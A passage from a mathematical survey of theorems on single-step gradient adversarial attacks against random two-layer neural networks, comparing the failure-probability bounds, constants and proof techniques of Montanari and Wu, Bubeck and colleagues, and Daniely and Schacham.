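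At θ = 0 the function h_θ is zero, so G(0) = 0. Because G is continuous, its largest value on a small enough cube around 0 is small with high probability. For m beyond some threshold, the same is true of Gₘ. The point (μ, β, γ) eventually lies in this cube, so Gₘ(μ, β, γ) tends to zero in probability. The proof shows that the threshold exists but gives no value for it. Montanari and Wu call the lemma "the main step in which we lose quantitative control of success probability" and expect a more explicit approach to recover concrete bounds.

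That expectation looks right, because the proof of the lemma is fairly explicit. Changing θ changes h_θ by at most the distance moved times a polynomial in |b|, |g| and |u| that has a finite second moment. So about η⁻³ pairs of functions, with the two functions in each pair a distance η apart, are enough for every h_θ to lie between the two members of some pair. Montanari and Wu then use this count in a textbook theorem that gives convergence. Using the same count in a standard maximal inequality shows instead that, for every m, the average of the largest |Gₘ| on a cube of half-width r is at most Kr, where K depends only on σ. This bound isn't in the paper, but it also applies to polynomially growing activations. So the Lipschitz assumption in their non-asymptotic theorem seems convenient but unnecessary at this point in the proof.

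*Quantitative CLTs in Deep Neural Networks* (Favaro, Hanin and colleagues, 2023) shows that the distance between a random network of fixed depth and its limiting Gaussian process shrinks like a power of the width, and that the same holds for the derivatives. *Non-asymptotic approximations of neural networks by Gaussian processes* (2021) gives bounds that depend on both width and input dimension, but their rate depends on the smoothness of the activation and is typically slower than any power.

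These results do not transfer directly to the attack. *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence* (2026) distinguishes rates at a fixed finite set of inputs from rates for the network as a random function. A result for fixed inputs does not cover the altered input x′, because x′ depends on the weights, and a result for all inputs at once must cover d dimensions. Gaussian conditioning reduces the problem to a family of functions with only three parameters.

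The proof also uses only the largest value of Gₘ on a small cube, so it does not need the full convergence of Gₘ. *Gaussian approximation of suprema of empirical processes* (Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and Kato, 2012) approximates such maxima without approximating the whole random function. *Gaussian and Bootstrap Approximations for Suprema of Empirical Processes* (2023) explains that early bounds of this type require the variance of the limiting process to stay above some positive number, then derives bounds that do not. G fails this requirement because its variance is zero at θ = 0. These methods describe the distribution of the maximum, but the attack only requires the maximum to be small, so the simpler maximal inequality is enough.

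### A further loss in the size of the intended change

The proof finishes the calculation by replacing Q(μ, β, γ) with its value at θ = 0, which is E[σ′(g)²]. The dominated convergence theorem justifies this in the limit, but again gives no rate of convergence.

For ReLU we can compute Q exactly, because it is the probability that a neuron is active both before and after the attack. For two correlated Gaussians this probability is

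Q = 1/2 − arctan(ρ)/(2π), with ρ = √(β² + γ²)/(1 − μ)

In the example, ρ is 0.115 and Q is 0.482 instead of 0.5, so the attack changes the output by 3.6% less than the limit predicts.

For other activations, Q can approach its limit much more slowly. Suppose σ′(t) is the sum over j of 2⁻ʲcos(ωⱼt), with frequencies ωⱼ that increase very fast. This slope is bounded and continuous, so σ is Lipschitz. But the noise γu, whose size is about ε/√d, randomizes the phase of every cosine with frequency well above √d/ε, so those terms contribute almost nothing to Q. By choosing frequencies that increase fast enough, we can make Q approach its limit as slowly as we like. A Lipschitz assumption alone therefore can't give a rate for this step. An explicit theorem has to require that Q is large enough at the given d and m, and the threshold then depends on the fine structure of the activation.

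### The limiting success probability at a fixed step

If the step size tends to a positive constant S, the steps above show that the attack moves the output towards zero, and possibly past it, by an amount that tends to S·E[σ′(g)²]. The output itself tends to a Gaussian with variance E[σ(g)²]. Montanari and Wu conclude that the success probability tends to the probability that this Gaussian is smaller in absolute value than the shift. They leave the result in that form, but it is easy to rewrite in terms of the perturbation size. The gradient's length tends to √E[σ′(g)²], so ε tends to S√E[σ′(g)²], and

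P(attack succeeds) → 2Φ(ε√(E[σ′(g)²]/E[σ(g)²])) − 1

For ReLU, both averages are 1/2 and the limit is 2Φ(ε) − 1, as for a linear classifier. The limit is the same for any activation made of two straight lines that meet at the origin, because σ(g) = gσ′(g) and the slope depends only on the sign of g, which is independent of its size. Since E[g²] = 1, the two averages are equal.

Other activations give other values:

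| Activation | E[σ(g)²] | E[σ′(g)²] | Limiting success probability at ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | 1 | 1 | 95.4% |
| ReLU | 0.5 | 0.5 | 95.4% |
| t² | 3 | 4 | 97.9% |
| softplus | 0.92 | 0.29 | 74% |

Softplus networks are harder to attack because a softplus neuron's average output is about 0.8. These averages, multiplied by the random output weights, add up to a random offset in f that barely changes when x moves. ReLU neurons also have a positive average output, but it is smaller.

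The activation σ(t) = t + 10 is an extreme, artificial example that meets every condition of the theorem. It makes the network a linear function plus a random offset with standard deviation 10, and the limiting success probability at ε = 2 is only 16%. To reach 95%, the attacker needs ε ≈ 19.7, which at d = 784 is 70% of the length of the input. That is not a small perturbation, and no other attack does better because the function is linear. The theorem still holds for this network because 19.7 becomes negligible compared with √d as d grows, but the ratio falls to 1% only when d is almost four million.

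### Choosing the step sizes

The limiting success probability is below one at any fixed step size. To reach one, Montanari and Wu let the step size grow with d, using a diagonal argument. For each positive whole number n, they choose a constant step size Sₙ whose limiting failure probability is below 1/n. The actual failure probability with this step size is then at most 1/n from some dimension dₙ onwards. They increase dₙ if necessary until Sₙ is below both the cap ξ at dₙ and √dₙ/n. The attack then uses step size Sₙ for all dimensions from dₙ up to dₙ₊₁.

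We can calculate the heights of the stairs from the limiting formula. For ReLU, getting the limiting failure probability below 1/10 requires a step size just above 2.33, getting it below 1/100 requires one above 3.64, and getting it below 1/1,000 requires one above 4.65. We can't calculate the dimensions at which the staircase rises, because dₙ comes from a limit without a rate. So we can't tell which of these step sizes the proof prescribes at d = 3,072.

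The theorem therefore guarantees that a successful sequence of attacks exists but doesn't fully specify it. Replacing the unknown staircase with an explicit sequence such as ln d would need a further argument, because the proof only covers steps that grow slowly enough. A longer step could fail if the output changes sign a second time further along the line. An attacker who can evaluate the network can try several step sizes and keep one that works, but the theorem doesn't bound the failure probability of a particular step.

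### Why no single rate fits the theorem

The linear classifier example showed that no single rate holds for all the step sizes the theorem allows. The limiting formula and a second use of the diagonal argument extend this result to other activations, though Montanari and Wu do not state the extension.

Fix an activation and a rule for how m grows with d, and let r(d) be a proposed bound on the failure probability under every cap, with r(d) tending to zero. Let qₙ be the limiting failure probability at step size n. For ReLU, q₁ is 48%, q₂ is 16%, q₃ is 3.4% and q₄ is 0.5%, and qₙ is never zero. The proof's limit holds for every convergent sequence of step sizes and varies continuously with the step, so there is a dimension Dₙ beyond which every step size up to n fails with probability greater than qₙ/2. Since r(d) tends to zero, we can also choose Dₙ large enough that r(d) stays below qₙ/2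 beyond it.

We can now choose a cap ξ_d that rises from n − 1 towards n as d goes from Dₙ to Dₙ₊₁. This cap increases to infinity, so the theorem applies and some sequence of steps below the cap succeeds with probability tending to one. But at every dimension from D₁ onwards, every step below the cap fails with probability greater than r(d), so the proposed rate is wrong for this cap. The same construction rules out any other proposed rate.

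A useful rate must therefore be given for a stated step size, so in their theorem for Lipschitz activations, Montanari and Wu first choose a target failure probability and then compute a constant step size from it.

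## An explicit failure bound for two-layer networks of any width

To get a rate, Montanari and Wu bound the fluctuation Gₘ at every finite width instead of passing to its limit. Their theorem still holds for arbitrarily large widths.

### The theorem and its conditions

The network has Gaussian weights and the input x is fixed with length √d, as before. The activation σ must be Lipschitz with a constant L ≥ 1 and must not be constant, and its slope σ′ must be continuous almost everywhere. Choose a small probability ξ, which has nothing to do with the cap ξ_d on the step sizes in the earlier theorem. If d and m are large enough and the step size s has a prescribed value, then

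P(attack fails) ≤ 3ξ + C₀[exp(−cd) + (σ(0)⁴ + L⁴)/m + 2L(d^(−1/4) + m^(−1/4))]

Here c and C₀ are positive constants that do not depend on the activation. Montanari and Wu do not compute them. The prescribed step size is

s = 4√(ln(C₀/ξ)·(E[σ(g)²] + 1)) / (√c·E[σ′(g)²])

where g is a standard Gaussian. It grows like √ln(1/ξ), which is also how the perturbation size for a linear classifier depends on the tolerated failure probability.

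The table lists the remaining conditions. The last column evaluates them for ReLU with ξ = 0.01, C₀ = 1 and c = 0.5. These values of the constants are invented for illustration.

| Condition | What it secures in the proof | ReLU illustration |
|---|---|---|
| d ≥ s²C₀(σ(0)² + L²)/ξ | \|μ\| is at most d^(−1/2) | d ≥ 88,000 |
| d ≥ 4L⁴s² ln²(C₀/ξ)/c² | random variation in β shifts the output by at most 1 | d ≥ 300,000 |
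| d ≥ 16s⁴(1 + E[σ(g)²])² | \|γ\| is at most d^(−1/4) | d ≥ 2.8 × 10⁷ |
| m ≥ s⁴ | \|β\| is at most 2m^(−1/4) | m ≥ 780,000 |
| Q̃ ≥ E[σ′(g)²]/2 | the intended change is at least half its limiting value | always true |
| ξ ≤ C₀ exp(−9c) | the step is long enough to absorb the errors | ξ ≤ 0.011 |

As in the earlier proof, μ, β and γ describe how the attack alters the input to each hidden neuron, and Q(μ, β, γ) sets the size of the intended change in the output. Q̃ is the smallest value of Q when the three coefficients stay within the limits in the table. For ReLU, Q never falls below 1/4, so the condition on Q̃ holds automatically. For softplus, whose slope changes gradually, a short calculation shows that the condition holds once d and m are both at least 100. At any given size, the condition can fail for an activation built from very fast cosines, like the earlier one.

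Montanari and Wu summarise the size conditions as requiring d to exceed a threshold of order ln(1/ξ)/ξ, and m to exceed one that is only polylogarithmic in 1/ξ. The d threshold comes from the first row of the table. But in the ReLU illustration, the third row is the strictest until ξ falls to about 1/78,000, so the summary applies to very small ξ. It also omits the condition on Q̃.

For a fixed ξ, the bound never drops below 3ξ, however large the network, because only the other terms shrink. Letting ξ shrink as d grows turns the bound into a convergence rate. With ξ = d^(−1/4), for example, the step size grows like √ln d, the conditions on d hold once d is large enough, and the failure probability is at most of order d^(−1/4) + m^(−1/4). The width must then be at least of order (ln d)², which is a mild requirement.

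### Replacing the uniform central limit theorem

Like the earlier proof, the new one controls the largest value of Gₘ on a small cube around zero that probably contains μ, β and γ, but it does so at finite sizes and for a cube of known half-width r.

The first tool is symmetrization, which replaces a centred sum by a sum with random signs. Let e₁, …, eₘ be independent fair coin flips worth +1 or −1, and define

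Rₘ(θ) = (1/√m) Σ eᵢh_θ(bᵢ, gᵢ, uᵢ)

where h_θ is the contribution of one neuron to the change in the output. The average of the largest Gₘ on the cube is at most twice the average of the largest Rₘ. To see why, subtract a second, independent sample from the first. Each term of the difference is symmetric about zero, so random signs leave its distribution unchanged, and splitting the difference back into two samples costs the factor of two.

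The benefit is that we can now fix all the weights and treat only the coin flips as random. For two parameter values θ and θ′, the difference Rₘ(θ) − Rₘ(θ′) is a sum of coin flips with fixed coefficients. Such a sum is sub-Gaussian, which means that its tails fall at least as fast as those of some Gaussian. The Lipschitz assumption limits its scale to the distance ‖θ − θ′‖ times the root mean square, over the neurons, of

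Mᵢ = L|bᵢ|√(gᵢ² + L²bᵢ² + uᵢ²)

For ReLU, Mᵢ² has mean 5. Nearby parameter values therefore give nearly equal sums.

Dudley's entropy integral turns this into a bound on the maximum. Let N(x) be the smallest number of balls of radius x that cover the parameter set. The average maximum of a sub-Gaussian process is at most a constant times the integral of √ln N(x) over all radii x. The proof approximates each parameter value on finer and finer grids and adds up the largest jumps between successive grids. A three-dimensional cube of half-width r needs at most (1 + 4r/x)³ balls, which makes the integral a fixed multiple of r. So the average maximum of Gₘ over the cube is at most a constant times r, at every width m.

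This last bound depends on d and m only through r, because the cube has only three dimensions. Covering a ball of possible inputs instead would multiply the integral by about √d.

The last step uses Markov's inequality, which bounds the probability that a non-negative random variable exceeds a level η by its mean divided by η. The inequality applies to the maximum of Gₘ on the cube, which is non-negative because Gₘ is zero at θ = 0. The probability that Gₘ exceeds η somewhere on the cube is therefore at most a constant times r/η. The same argument covers large negative values.

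The Lipschitz assumption allows c and C₀ to be universal, because the bound then depends on σ only through L and σ(0). A bound proportional to r also holds for polynomially growing activations, but its constant depends on σ in an unspecified way. The Lipschitz assumption also gives σ(g)² exponentially decaying tails, which the proof uses when it applies Bernstein's inequality, a bound for sums of such variables, to the variance of the output. This step would fail for σ(t) = t², because σ(g)² = g⁴ has heavier tails.

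Two slips in the proof affect the stated constants. The root mean square of Mᵢ grows like L², so the last term of the theorem should contain L² instead of L. The proof also bounds γ using the average of σ(g)², although the definition of γ involves σ′(g)². Neither slip changes the constants for ReLU, because L is 1 and the two averages are equal.

Each term of the failure bound pays for one way in which the argument can go wrong:

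| Term | Event | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| ξ | μ is unusually large | Chebyshev's inequality |
| ξ | β is far from its typical value ±s/√m | Bernstein's inequality |
| ξ | the original output f(x) is unusually large | Gaussian tail bound |
| C₀ exp(−cd) | a d-dimensional Gaussian vector is much too long, which inflates γ | Bernstein's inequality |
| C₀(σ(0)⁴ + L⁴)/m | an average over the m neurons is far from its mean | mainly Chebyshev's inequality |
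| 2C₀L(d^(−1/4) + m^(−1/4)) | Gₘ moves the output by more than 1 | symmetrization, Dudley's integral, Markov's inequality |

For large networks and small ξ, the last row dominates.

### Where the exponent 1/4 comes from

The theorem is a simplified corollary of a more flexible lemma. The lemma has three adjustable margins: η for the fluctuation Gₘ, η₁ for μ and η₂ for β. It bounds the failure probability by

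C₀[(σ(0)² + L²)/η₁² + exp(−cη₂) + exp(−cd) + (σ(0)⁴ + L⁴)/m + exp(−cη₃²) + Lr/η]

where the half-width r is the largest of the three numbers

sη₁/d,  s/√m + 2sη₂/√(dm),  2s√(1 + E[σ(g)²])/√d

and η₃ measures how much of the intended change is left to flip the output after subtracting the errors:

η₃ = (sQ − η − 2sL²η₂/√d − 1)/√(1 + E[σ(g)²])

In this formula Q stands for its smallest value over the likely range of μ, β and γ, and η₃ has to be positive.

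If η₁ and η₂ are at most √d, each of the three numbers is at most a constant times s/√d or s/√m. With η = 1, as in the theorem, the lemma's error from Gₘ is therefore of order s(d^(−1/2) + m^(−1/2)). Montanari and Wu do not comment on the difference between this exponent of 1/2 and the theorem's, so this is a reading of their lemma, but we can check it by substituting the theorem's conditions into r.

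The condition m ≥ s⁴ means s ≤ m^(1/4), so s/√m ≤ m^(−1/4). Likewise, d ≥ 16s⁴(1 + E[σ(g)²])² means 2s√(1 + E[σ(g)²]) ≤ d^(1/4), so the third number is at most d^(−1/4). The first condition on d makes sη₁/d at most d^(−1/2), and the second makes the extra part of the middle number at most m^(−1/2). Adding these bounds gives the theorem's term 2(d^(−1/4) + m^(−1/4)). This removes s from the bound but halves the exponent.

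The simplification makes the bound much looser in large networks. In the ReLU illustration, the step size is 29.7. At d = m = 2.56 × 10¹⁰, the theorem's last term is 1%, while Lr/η in the lemma is 0.05%.

The lemma also lets us remove s while keeping the exponent, because s cancels in r/η if η grows in proportion to s. For ReLU, we can take η = s/16, η₁ = √d, η₂ a constant multiple of ln d, and s a constant multiple of √(ln d). The failure probability is then at most of order d^(−1/2) + m^(−1/2).

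### Putting numbers in

The next table sums the theorem's terms that depend on d and m, for ReLU with C₀ = 1. It then adds 3ξ, with ξ = 0.01, wherever the conditions hold with c = 0.5.

| d = m | Terms in d and m | Failure bound with ξ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 784 | 76% | conditions fail |
| 3,072 | 54% | conditions fail |
| 150,528 | 20% | conditions fail |
| 2.8 × 10⁷ | 5.5% | 8.5% |
| 2.6 × 10¹⁰ | 1.0% | 4.0% |

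There is no bound in the first three rows. The theorem doesn't apply at d = m = 3,072, so the 54% there is only what the terms would contribute if it did. To bring the whole bound down to 1%, we would have to both reduce ξ and take d and m near 10¹¹.

Better values of c and C₀ would not bring the theorem down to ordinary image sizes. The condition ξ ≤ C₀ exp(−9c) implies that ln(C₀/ξ)/c is at least 9. For ReLU, s² is 96 times this ratio, so s² ≥ 864 whatever the constants are. The other conditions then require at least 746,496 hidden neurons and about 2.7 × 10⁷ input coordinates, as many as in a 9-megapixel colour image. Since s is at least 29.4 and the gradient has length about 0.7, the perturbation size is at least about 21. That would be 38% of the input's length at d = 3,072, but it is 0.4% at the smallest dimension the theorem allows.

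The value c = 0.5 is optimistic. It is the best exponent for a Gaussian tail, but the term exp(−cd) bounds the probability that the average of d squared Gaussians exceeds 2. That probability falls only like exp(−0.153d). If the same c is used for both bounds, it can be at most 0.153, and the dimension threshold at ξ = 0.01 rises from 2.8 × 10⁷ to 3 × 10⁸.

C₀ matters more, because if it is 10 times larger, d and m must be 10,000 times larger before the last term falls to 1%. To estimate the C₀ that the proof would give, we can use a common version of Dudley's bound, which has a constant factor of 12. For ReLU, combining this factor with the one from symmetrization and the mean of Mᵢ² bounds the average of the largest Gₘ by about 225r. Allowing for both signs makes C₀ about 450, and the last term then falls to 1% only near d = m = 10²¹.

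Most of that factor comes from loose bounds in the proof. When r is small and m is large, Gₘ is nearly linear on the cube, and for ReLU its largest absolute value there is about 2r on average. So C₀ = 1 is too small even for a perfect version of this argument, but it is much closer than 450 to the real behaviour of Gₘ.

The lemma does better than the theorem at moderate sizes. For a ReLU network with d = m = 150,528, still using C₀ = 1 and c = 0.5, setting s = 40, η = 10, η₁ = 50 and η₂ = 12 bounds the failure probability by about 3% for a perturbation of about 7% of the input's length. At d = m = 3,072, the same choices give no guarantee, because the error allowances exceed the intended change. With C₀ = 450, the bound at d = m = 150,528 would exceed 1 and so be vacuous.

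### A vacuous bound beside an accurate limit

The limiting formula for ReLU gives a failure probability of 1% at ε ≈ 2.6, which is 4.6% of the input's length when d = 3,072. The theorem uses a perturbation eight times as long, ε = 21. At that length, the limiting formula gives a failure probability of about 10⁻⁹⁷, while the illustrative form of the theorem guarantees a failure probability of at most 8.5% when d = m = 2.8 × 10⁷.

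No theorem here bounds the limiting formula's error at d = 3,072, but we can correct the formula for the largest known effect. At d = m = 3,072 and ε = 2.6, Q is 0.487 instead of 0.5, so the intended change is 2.6% smaller than in the limit. This raises the estimated failure probability from 1% to about 1.2%. This estimate, checked by simulation, is far more useful than the theorem for predicting how often the attack fails on random networks of a particular size.

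A large bound is also no evidence that the attack is unreliable. If the best available bound is 54%, the true failure probability may be 50% or one in a million. Similarly, a network with d = 3,072 fails the theorem's conditions because the proof needs a larger d to control its error terms, not because the attack's behavior changes at 27 million coordinates.

The theorem gives a rate at which the failure probability must fall as the dimension grows, which a limit alone does not. For ReLU networks with m = d and a step size proportional to √ln d, an asymptotic guarantee would allow the failure probability to fall as slowly as 1/ln d. The theorem rules this out for a suitable constant of proportionality, because its d^(−1/4) rate is eventually much faster. This holds even though C₀ is unknown, since its value does not affect the exponent.

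If we hold d fixed above its threshold and let m grow without limit, the terms in m disappear and the rest of the bound stays the same. Extreme width therefore can't make a random network robust at any such d. This result is stronger than the earlier theorem, in which m and d both tend to infinity, because it gives a dimension above which the conclusion holds.

### Why the rate is only polynomial

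The slowest term in the bound comes from Markov's inequality, which uses only the mean of the largest Gₘ and doesn't account for how rarely that maximum is far above its mean. In a wide ReLU network with r = 0.01, for example, the largest |Gₘ| on the cube averages about 0.02, so Markov's inequality gives a bound of about 2% on the probability that it exceeds 1. For the Gaussian process that Gₘ approaches, the same probability is below 10⁻⁵⁰⁰.

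Applying Markov's inequality to the p-th power of the maximum, for p > 1, gives a faster rate with only a small change to the proof. Symmetrization and Dudley's method extend to these powers because Mᵢ has finite moments of every order. The term Lr/η then becomes (Kr/η)ᵖ, where K depends on p and L. Since r is of order s(d^(−1/2) + m^(−1/2)), taking p = 4 makes this term fall like 1/d² + 1/m², apart from powers of s. Montanari and Wu do not take this step.

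The terms that come from Chebyshev's inequality would then decay the slowest, in particular the one of order 1/m. They are similarly polynomial because Chebyshev's inequality uses only the variance. The averages over neurons in these terms involve products such as bᵢ²σ′(gᵢ)², which have exponentially falling tails when σ is Lipschitz, so Bernstein's inequality could replace Chebyshev's here too. The polynomial rate thus results from the choice of inequalities and is a poor guide to how often the attack actually fails. Covering arguments had already given exponentially small failure probabilities for two-layer networks, but they required an upper limit on the width.

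## Exponentially small failure probabilities for networks of limited width

The covering arguments began with Daniely and Schacham's study of ReLU networks with far fewer hidden neurons than input coordinates. Their attack is gradient flow, which follows the gradient continuously instead of taking one straight step. For two-layer networks whose width m grows with d but satisfies m = o(d), they prove that gradient flow flips the output's sign within a distance of order √ln d, with probability tending to one.

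The proof shows that the gradient stays large everywhere near x. For a ReLU network, the gradient is the sum of the vectors aᵢwᵢ over the active neurons. When m is much smaller than d, the weight vectors are nearly perpendicular to one another and can't cancel, so the gradient stays large if enough neurons remain active. Daniely and Schacham express this through a property they call surjectivity: the hidden weights map the unit ball of inputs onto a set that contains a ball of fixed radius in the m-dimensional space of neuron inputs. No linear map can do this if m is larger than d, so the proof can't cover wide networks, though Daniely and Schacham conjectured that the result also holds for those networks.

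Their theorem gives no rate, but the two-layer proof contains one. Its likeliest failure is that |f(x)| exceeds √ln d, the amount by which the flow is sure to change the output. Since f(x) is nearly Gaussian with variance 1/2, this happens with probability at most about 2/d. The other failures are exponentially unlikely in m or d. (The proof also needs m to grow faster than ln d, a condition that appears in their corollary but not in the theorem.)

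### Choosing the failure probability first

Bubeck and colleagues removed the restriction to narrow networks and needed only one gradient step. Their output weights are ±1/√m, and the input is again fixed with length √d. We first choose a tolerated failure probability γ and then use the step size

s = C√log(1/γ) / ‖∇f(x)‖²

To first order, a gradient step changes the output by s‖∇f(x)‖², so this choice fixes the intended change at C√log(1/γ). The perturbation size ε is also at most a constant times √log(1/γ). Here and below, C is a positive constant that may differ between formulas.

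As noted earlier, for activations that are both Lipschitz and smooth (their Theorem 1), the attack fails with probability at most γ if

m ≥ C log³(1/γ) and d ≥ C log(m/γ) log(1/γ)

Theorem 2 covers ReLU and reaches the same conclusion if

- m ≥ C log⁶(d) log(1/γ),
- d ≥ C log³(d) log(1/γ), and
- d/log d ≥ C log⁴(m) log(1/γ).

The width limit mentioned earlier comes from the last condition in both theorems. For ReLU, the limit is roughly exp(d^0.24), which eventually outgrows every power of d but grows slowly at first. It is only about 960 neurons at d = 3,072, which is fewer than the number of input coordinates, and about 39 million at d = 150,528.

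### Three inequalities that make the step work

Suppose f(x) is positive, and let V be the largest change in the gradient, measured by length, anywhere within distance ε of x. Integrating the gradient along the step gives

f(x′) ≤ f(x) − s‖∇f(x)‖ (‖∇f(x)‖ − V)

For smooth activations, Bubeck and colleagues scale σ so that its slope is at most 1, assume σ(0) = 0, and write c² for E[σ′(Z)²], where Z is a standard Gaussian. They then prove three inequalities, each of which fails with probability of order γ:

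- the output is not too large: |f(x)| ≤ 2√log(1/γ);
- the gradient is not too short: ‖∇f(x)‖ ≥ c/2;
- the gradient barely changes: V ≤ c/4.

The two gradient inequalities imply that the bracket is at least ‖∇f(x)‖/2. The output therefore falls by at least s‖∇f(x)‖²/2, and its sign flips if s‖∇f(x)‖² exceeds 4√log(1/γ).

### Bernstein's inequality

The output and the squared length of the gradient both reduce to sums over independent neurons, which Bernstein's inequality controls. Let X₁, …, Xₘ be independent with the same distribution and mean zero, and suppose that for some ν and κ the average of |Xᵢ|^q is at most (q!/2)ν²κ^(q−2) for every whole number q ≥ 2. For q = 2 this means that ν² bounds the variance. For larger q it means that the tails fall at least exponentially, on a scale set by κ. Then, with probability at least 1 − γ,

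X₁ + … + Xₘ ≤ ν√(2m log(1/γ)) + κ log(1/γ)

A Gaussian sum would give the square-root term. The other term accounts for the heavier tails and matters only when log(1/γ) is comparable to m.

For the output, Xᵢ is ±σ(wᵢ·x), and we can take ν = κ = 1. Dividing the sum by √m shows that f(x) is at most √(2 log(1/γ)) + log(1/γ)/√m, and the same bound holds for −f(x). For the gradient, the proof drops the component along x. Given the inputs to the hidden neurons, the rest of the gradient is exactly Gaussian, as in the conditioning argument of Montanari and Wu. Its squared length is close to the average of σ′(wᵢ·x)² over the neurons, which is close to c² by Bernstein's inequality.

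Chebyshev's inequality also bounds these sums, but far less tightly when γ is small. At γ = 10⁻⁶, it allows a sum as large as 1,000 standard deviations, while Bernstein's inequality allows about 5.3 if m is large. The rest of the proof depends on this difference because it applies Bernstein's inequality at failure probabilities far smaller than 10⁻⁶.

### Covering the ball with a finite net

V is harder to bound because the attack direction depends on the weights. Bubeck and colleagues therefore control the gradient at every point x + δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ R, where R is at least as large as the perturbation. The length of a vector is its largest inner product with a unit vector v, so they need a bound on

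Φ(v, δ) = v · (∇f(x) − ∇f(x + δ))

for all v and δ at once. For one fixed pair, Φ is a sum over neurons, and Bernstein's inequality gives, with probability at least 1 − γ,

Φ(v, δ) ≤ (4RL/d) √log(1/γ) (1 + √(log(1/γ)/m))

where L is now the Lipschitz constant of σ′. The factor 1/d arises because wᵢ·v has size about 1/√d and the shift in the neuron's input, wᵢ·δ, has size about R/√d.

There are infinitely many pairs, so the proof uses a net, a finite set of pairs such that every pair lies within a small distance ρ of some member. Each pair has 2d coordinates, so a net with about N = (10R/ρ)^(2d) members is enough. We apply Bernstein's inequality to each member with failure probability γ/N. By the union bound, the probability that the bound fails for at least one member is then at most γ.

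This replaces log(1/γ) by log(N/γ), which is 2d log(10R/ρ) + log(1/γ). Apart from logarithms, the bound on Φ increases only by a factor of order √d, from order 1/d to order 1/√d. With Chebyshev's inequality, the factor would be √N, which is exponential in d.

Pairs between members of the net still need a bound. Moving a pair by ρ changes Φ by at most about RL√m·ρ, so the proof takes ρ = 1/m. If log(1/γ) is at most d, the result is

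V ≤ C·RL (√(log(Rm)/d) + log(Rm)/√m)

In print, the term with √m contains log(1/γ) instead of log(Rm/γ). The constants in Theorem 1 can absorb this slip.

For example, take d = 3,072, m = 1,000, R = 10 and γ = 1%, with the softplus function shifted to pass through zero, σ(t) = log(1 + eᵗ) − log 2. The net has 10^30,720 members, and the proof's bound on V is about 8.2. The gradient has length about 0.54, so the bound is useless at this size. A perturbation of length 10 chosen independently of the weights would change the gradient by only about 0.04. The bound is much larger because the union bound has to cover the worst direction and because the proof loses constant and logarithmic factors.

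### Where the width limit comes from

The width m enters the term log(Rm)/d only through the spacing of the net. As m grows, the proof needs a finer net, which has more members for the union bound to cover. V stays small only if log m is small compared with d/R². With R² of order log(1/γ), the width limit is that log m must be small compared with d/log(1/γ).

The fine spacing is necessary only because of the factor √m in the bound on how fast Φ varies. This factor arises because the bound adds the contributions of all m neurons as if they had the same sign, although their random output weights make most of them cancel. Bubeck and colleagues call the bound "naive" and suggest that a better one might remove the width limit for smooth activations. Dudley's method, described above for a three-dimensional cube, seems able to do so. It uses a fine net only to control the small differences between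 neighbouring points, whereas a proof with a single net must control the whole fluctuation at every point of the finest net.

### ReLU at very small scales

With ReLU, a tiny change in δ can switch a neuron on or off and make the gradient jump. Φ therefore has no bounded rate of change, and a finer net alone doesn't help. Bubeck and colleagues instead count how many neurons switch.

A neuron can switch within distance ρ of a given point only if its input at that point is within about ρ of zero, which has probability of order ρ. The probability that at least 4d neurons switch near the same point is at most about (2mρ)^(4d). If ρ is about 1/m⁴, this remains small after a union bound over the whole net. So, with high probability, fewer than 4d neurons switch between any point and the nearest member of the net. A second union bound, over all sets of at most 4d neurons, shows that no such set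 contributes more than about √((d/m) log m) to the gradient. This bound is small only if m is much larger than d.

The first version of the paper therefore required m to be at least of order d log²(d), which left a gap around m = d between its result and that of Daniely and Schacham. The conference version closes the gap with a separate argument for narrower networks. Few neurons have an input at x within 1/log³(d) of zero. For any other neuron to switch, its input has to change by more than 1/log³(d), and the largest singular value of the weight matrix limits how many inputs a short perturbation can change by that much.

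As printed, this argument covers perturbations only up to √m/log⁶(d), so m must be of order log¹²(d) log(1/γ) instead of the log⁶(d) log(1/γ) in the theorem. The mismatch seems harmless because, for m ≤ d, the argument needs m to be only of order log(1/γ) if 1/log³(d) is replaced by a small constant.

The exponent 0.24 in the width limit also comes from the proof method. For a fixed δ, let p be the probability that a neuron switches, which is of order R/√d up to logarithms. Each term of Φ is zero unless its neuron switches, so the variance of a term should be about p/d. The proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to separate the size of wᵢ·v from the event of switching, which gives (√p)/d instead. After the union bound, log²(m)·p must be small, so log m can be at most about d^(1/4). With a variance of p/d, only log(m)·p would have to be small, so log m could be up to about √d. This agrees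 with the paper's remark that a modified proof allows widths up to exp(d^a) for any a below 1/2.

### How small the failure probability can be

To find the smallest failure probability that Theorem 1 allows at given sizes, we solve its conditions for γ. The condition on m gives log(1/γ) ≤ (m/C)^(1/3). In the condition on d, log(m/γ) is the sum of log m and log(1/γ), so it is enough that log(1/γ) is at most a small constant times both d/log m and √d. Hence the theorem applies with

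log(1/γ) = c₁ · min(m^(1/3), √d, d/log m)

for some constant c₁ > 0. The failure probability is then exponentially small in a power of the network's size.

If m = d, the smallest of the three terms is d^(1/3). For widths between d^(3/2) and exp(√d), it is √d, so the attack fails with probability at most exp(−c₁√d). The perturbation size must grow like √(log(1/γ)), which is of order d^(1/4) in this range. The linear classifier has the same tradeoff between perturbation size and reliability, since ε = √2·d^(1/4) gave a failure probability of at most 2 exp(−√d).

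The inequality for V gives a smaller failure probability than the theorem states. If log(1/γ) is at most d, the net argument works as long as R² log(Rm) is small compared with d and R² log²(Rm) is small compared with m. Since R² is of order log(1/γ), we can take log(1/γ) as large as a constant times the smaller of d/log(dm) and m/log²(dm). The cube root and the square root in the theorem come from simplifying the inequality for V too early.

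For ReLU, the conditions of Theorem 2 already have this nearly linear form. At such small failure probabilities, however, the perturbation is shorter than the input only by a constant or logarithmic factor. If log(1/γ) stays well below d, the perturbation becomes small relative to the input as d grows, but at realistic dimensions it is not much shorter.

### The constants for smooth activations and ReLU

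The proof of Theorem 1 contains enough numbers to check whether d = 3,072 is large enough for a useful γ. It is not. Bubeck and colleagues set s‖∇f(x)‖² to (32/c²)√log(1/γ), which is at least eight times what their inequalities require. The perturbation can then be as long as

R = (64/c³)√log(1/γ)

Since c is at most 1, R is at least 137 for γ = 1%, while an input with 3,072 coordinates has length 55.

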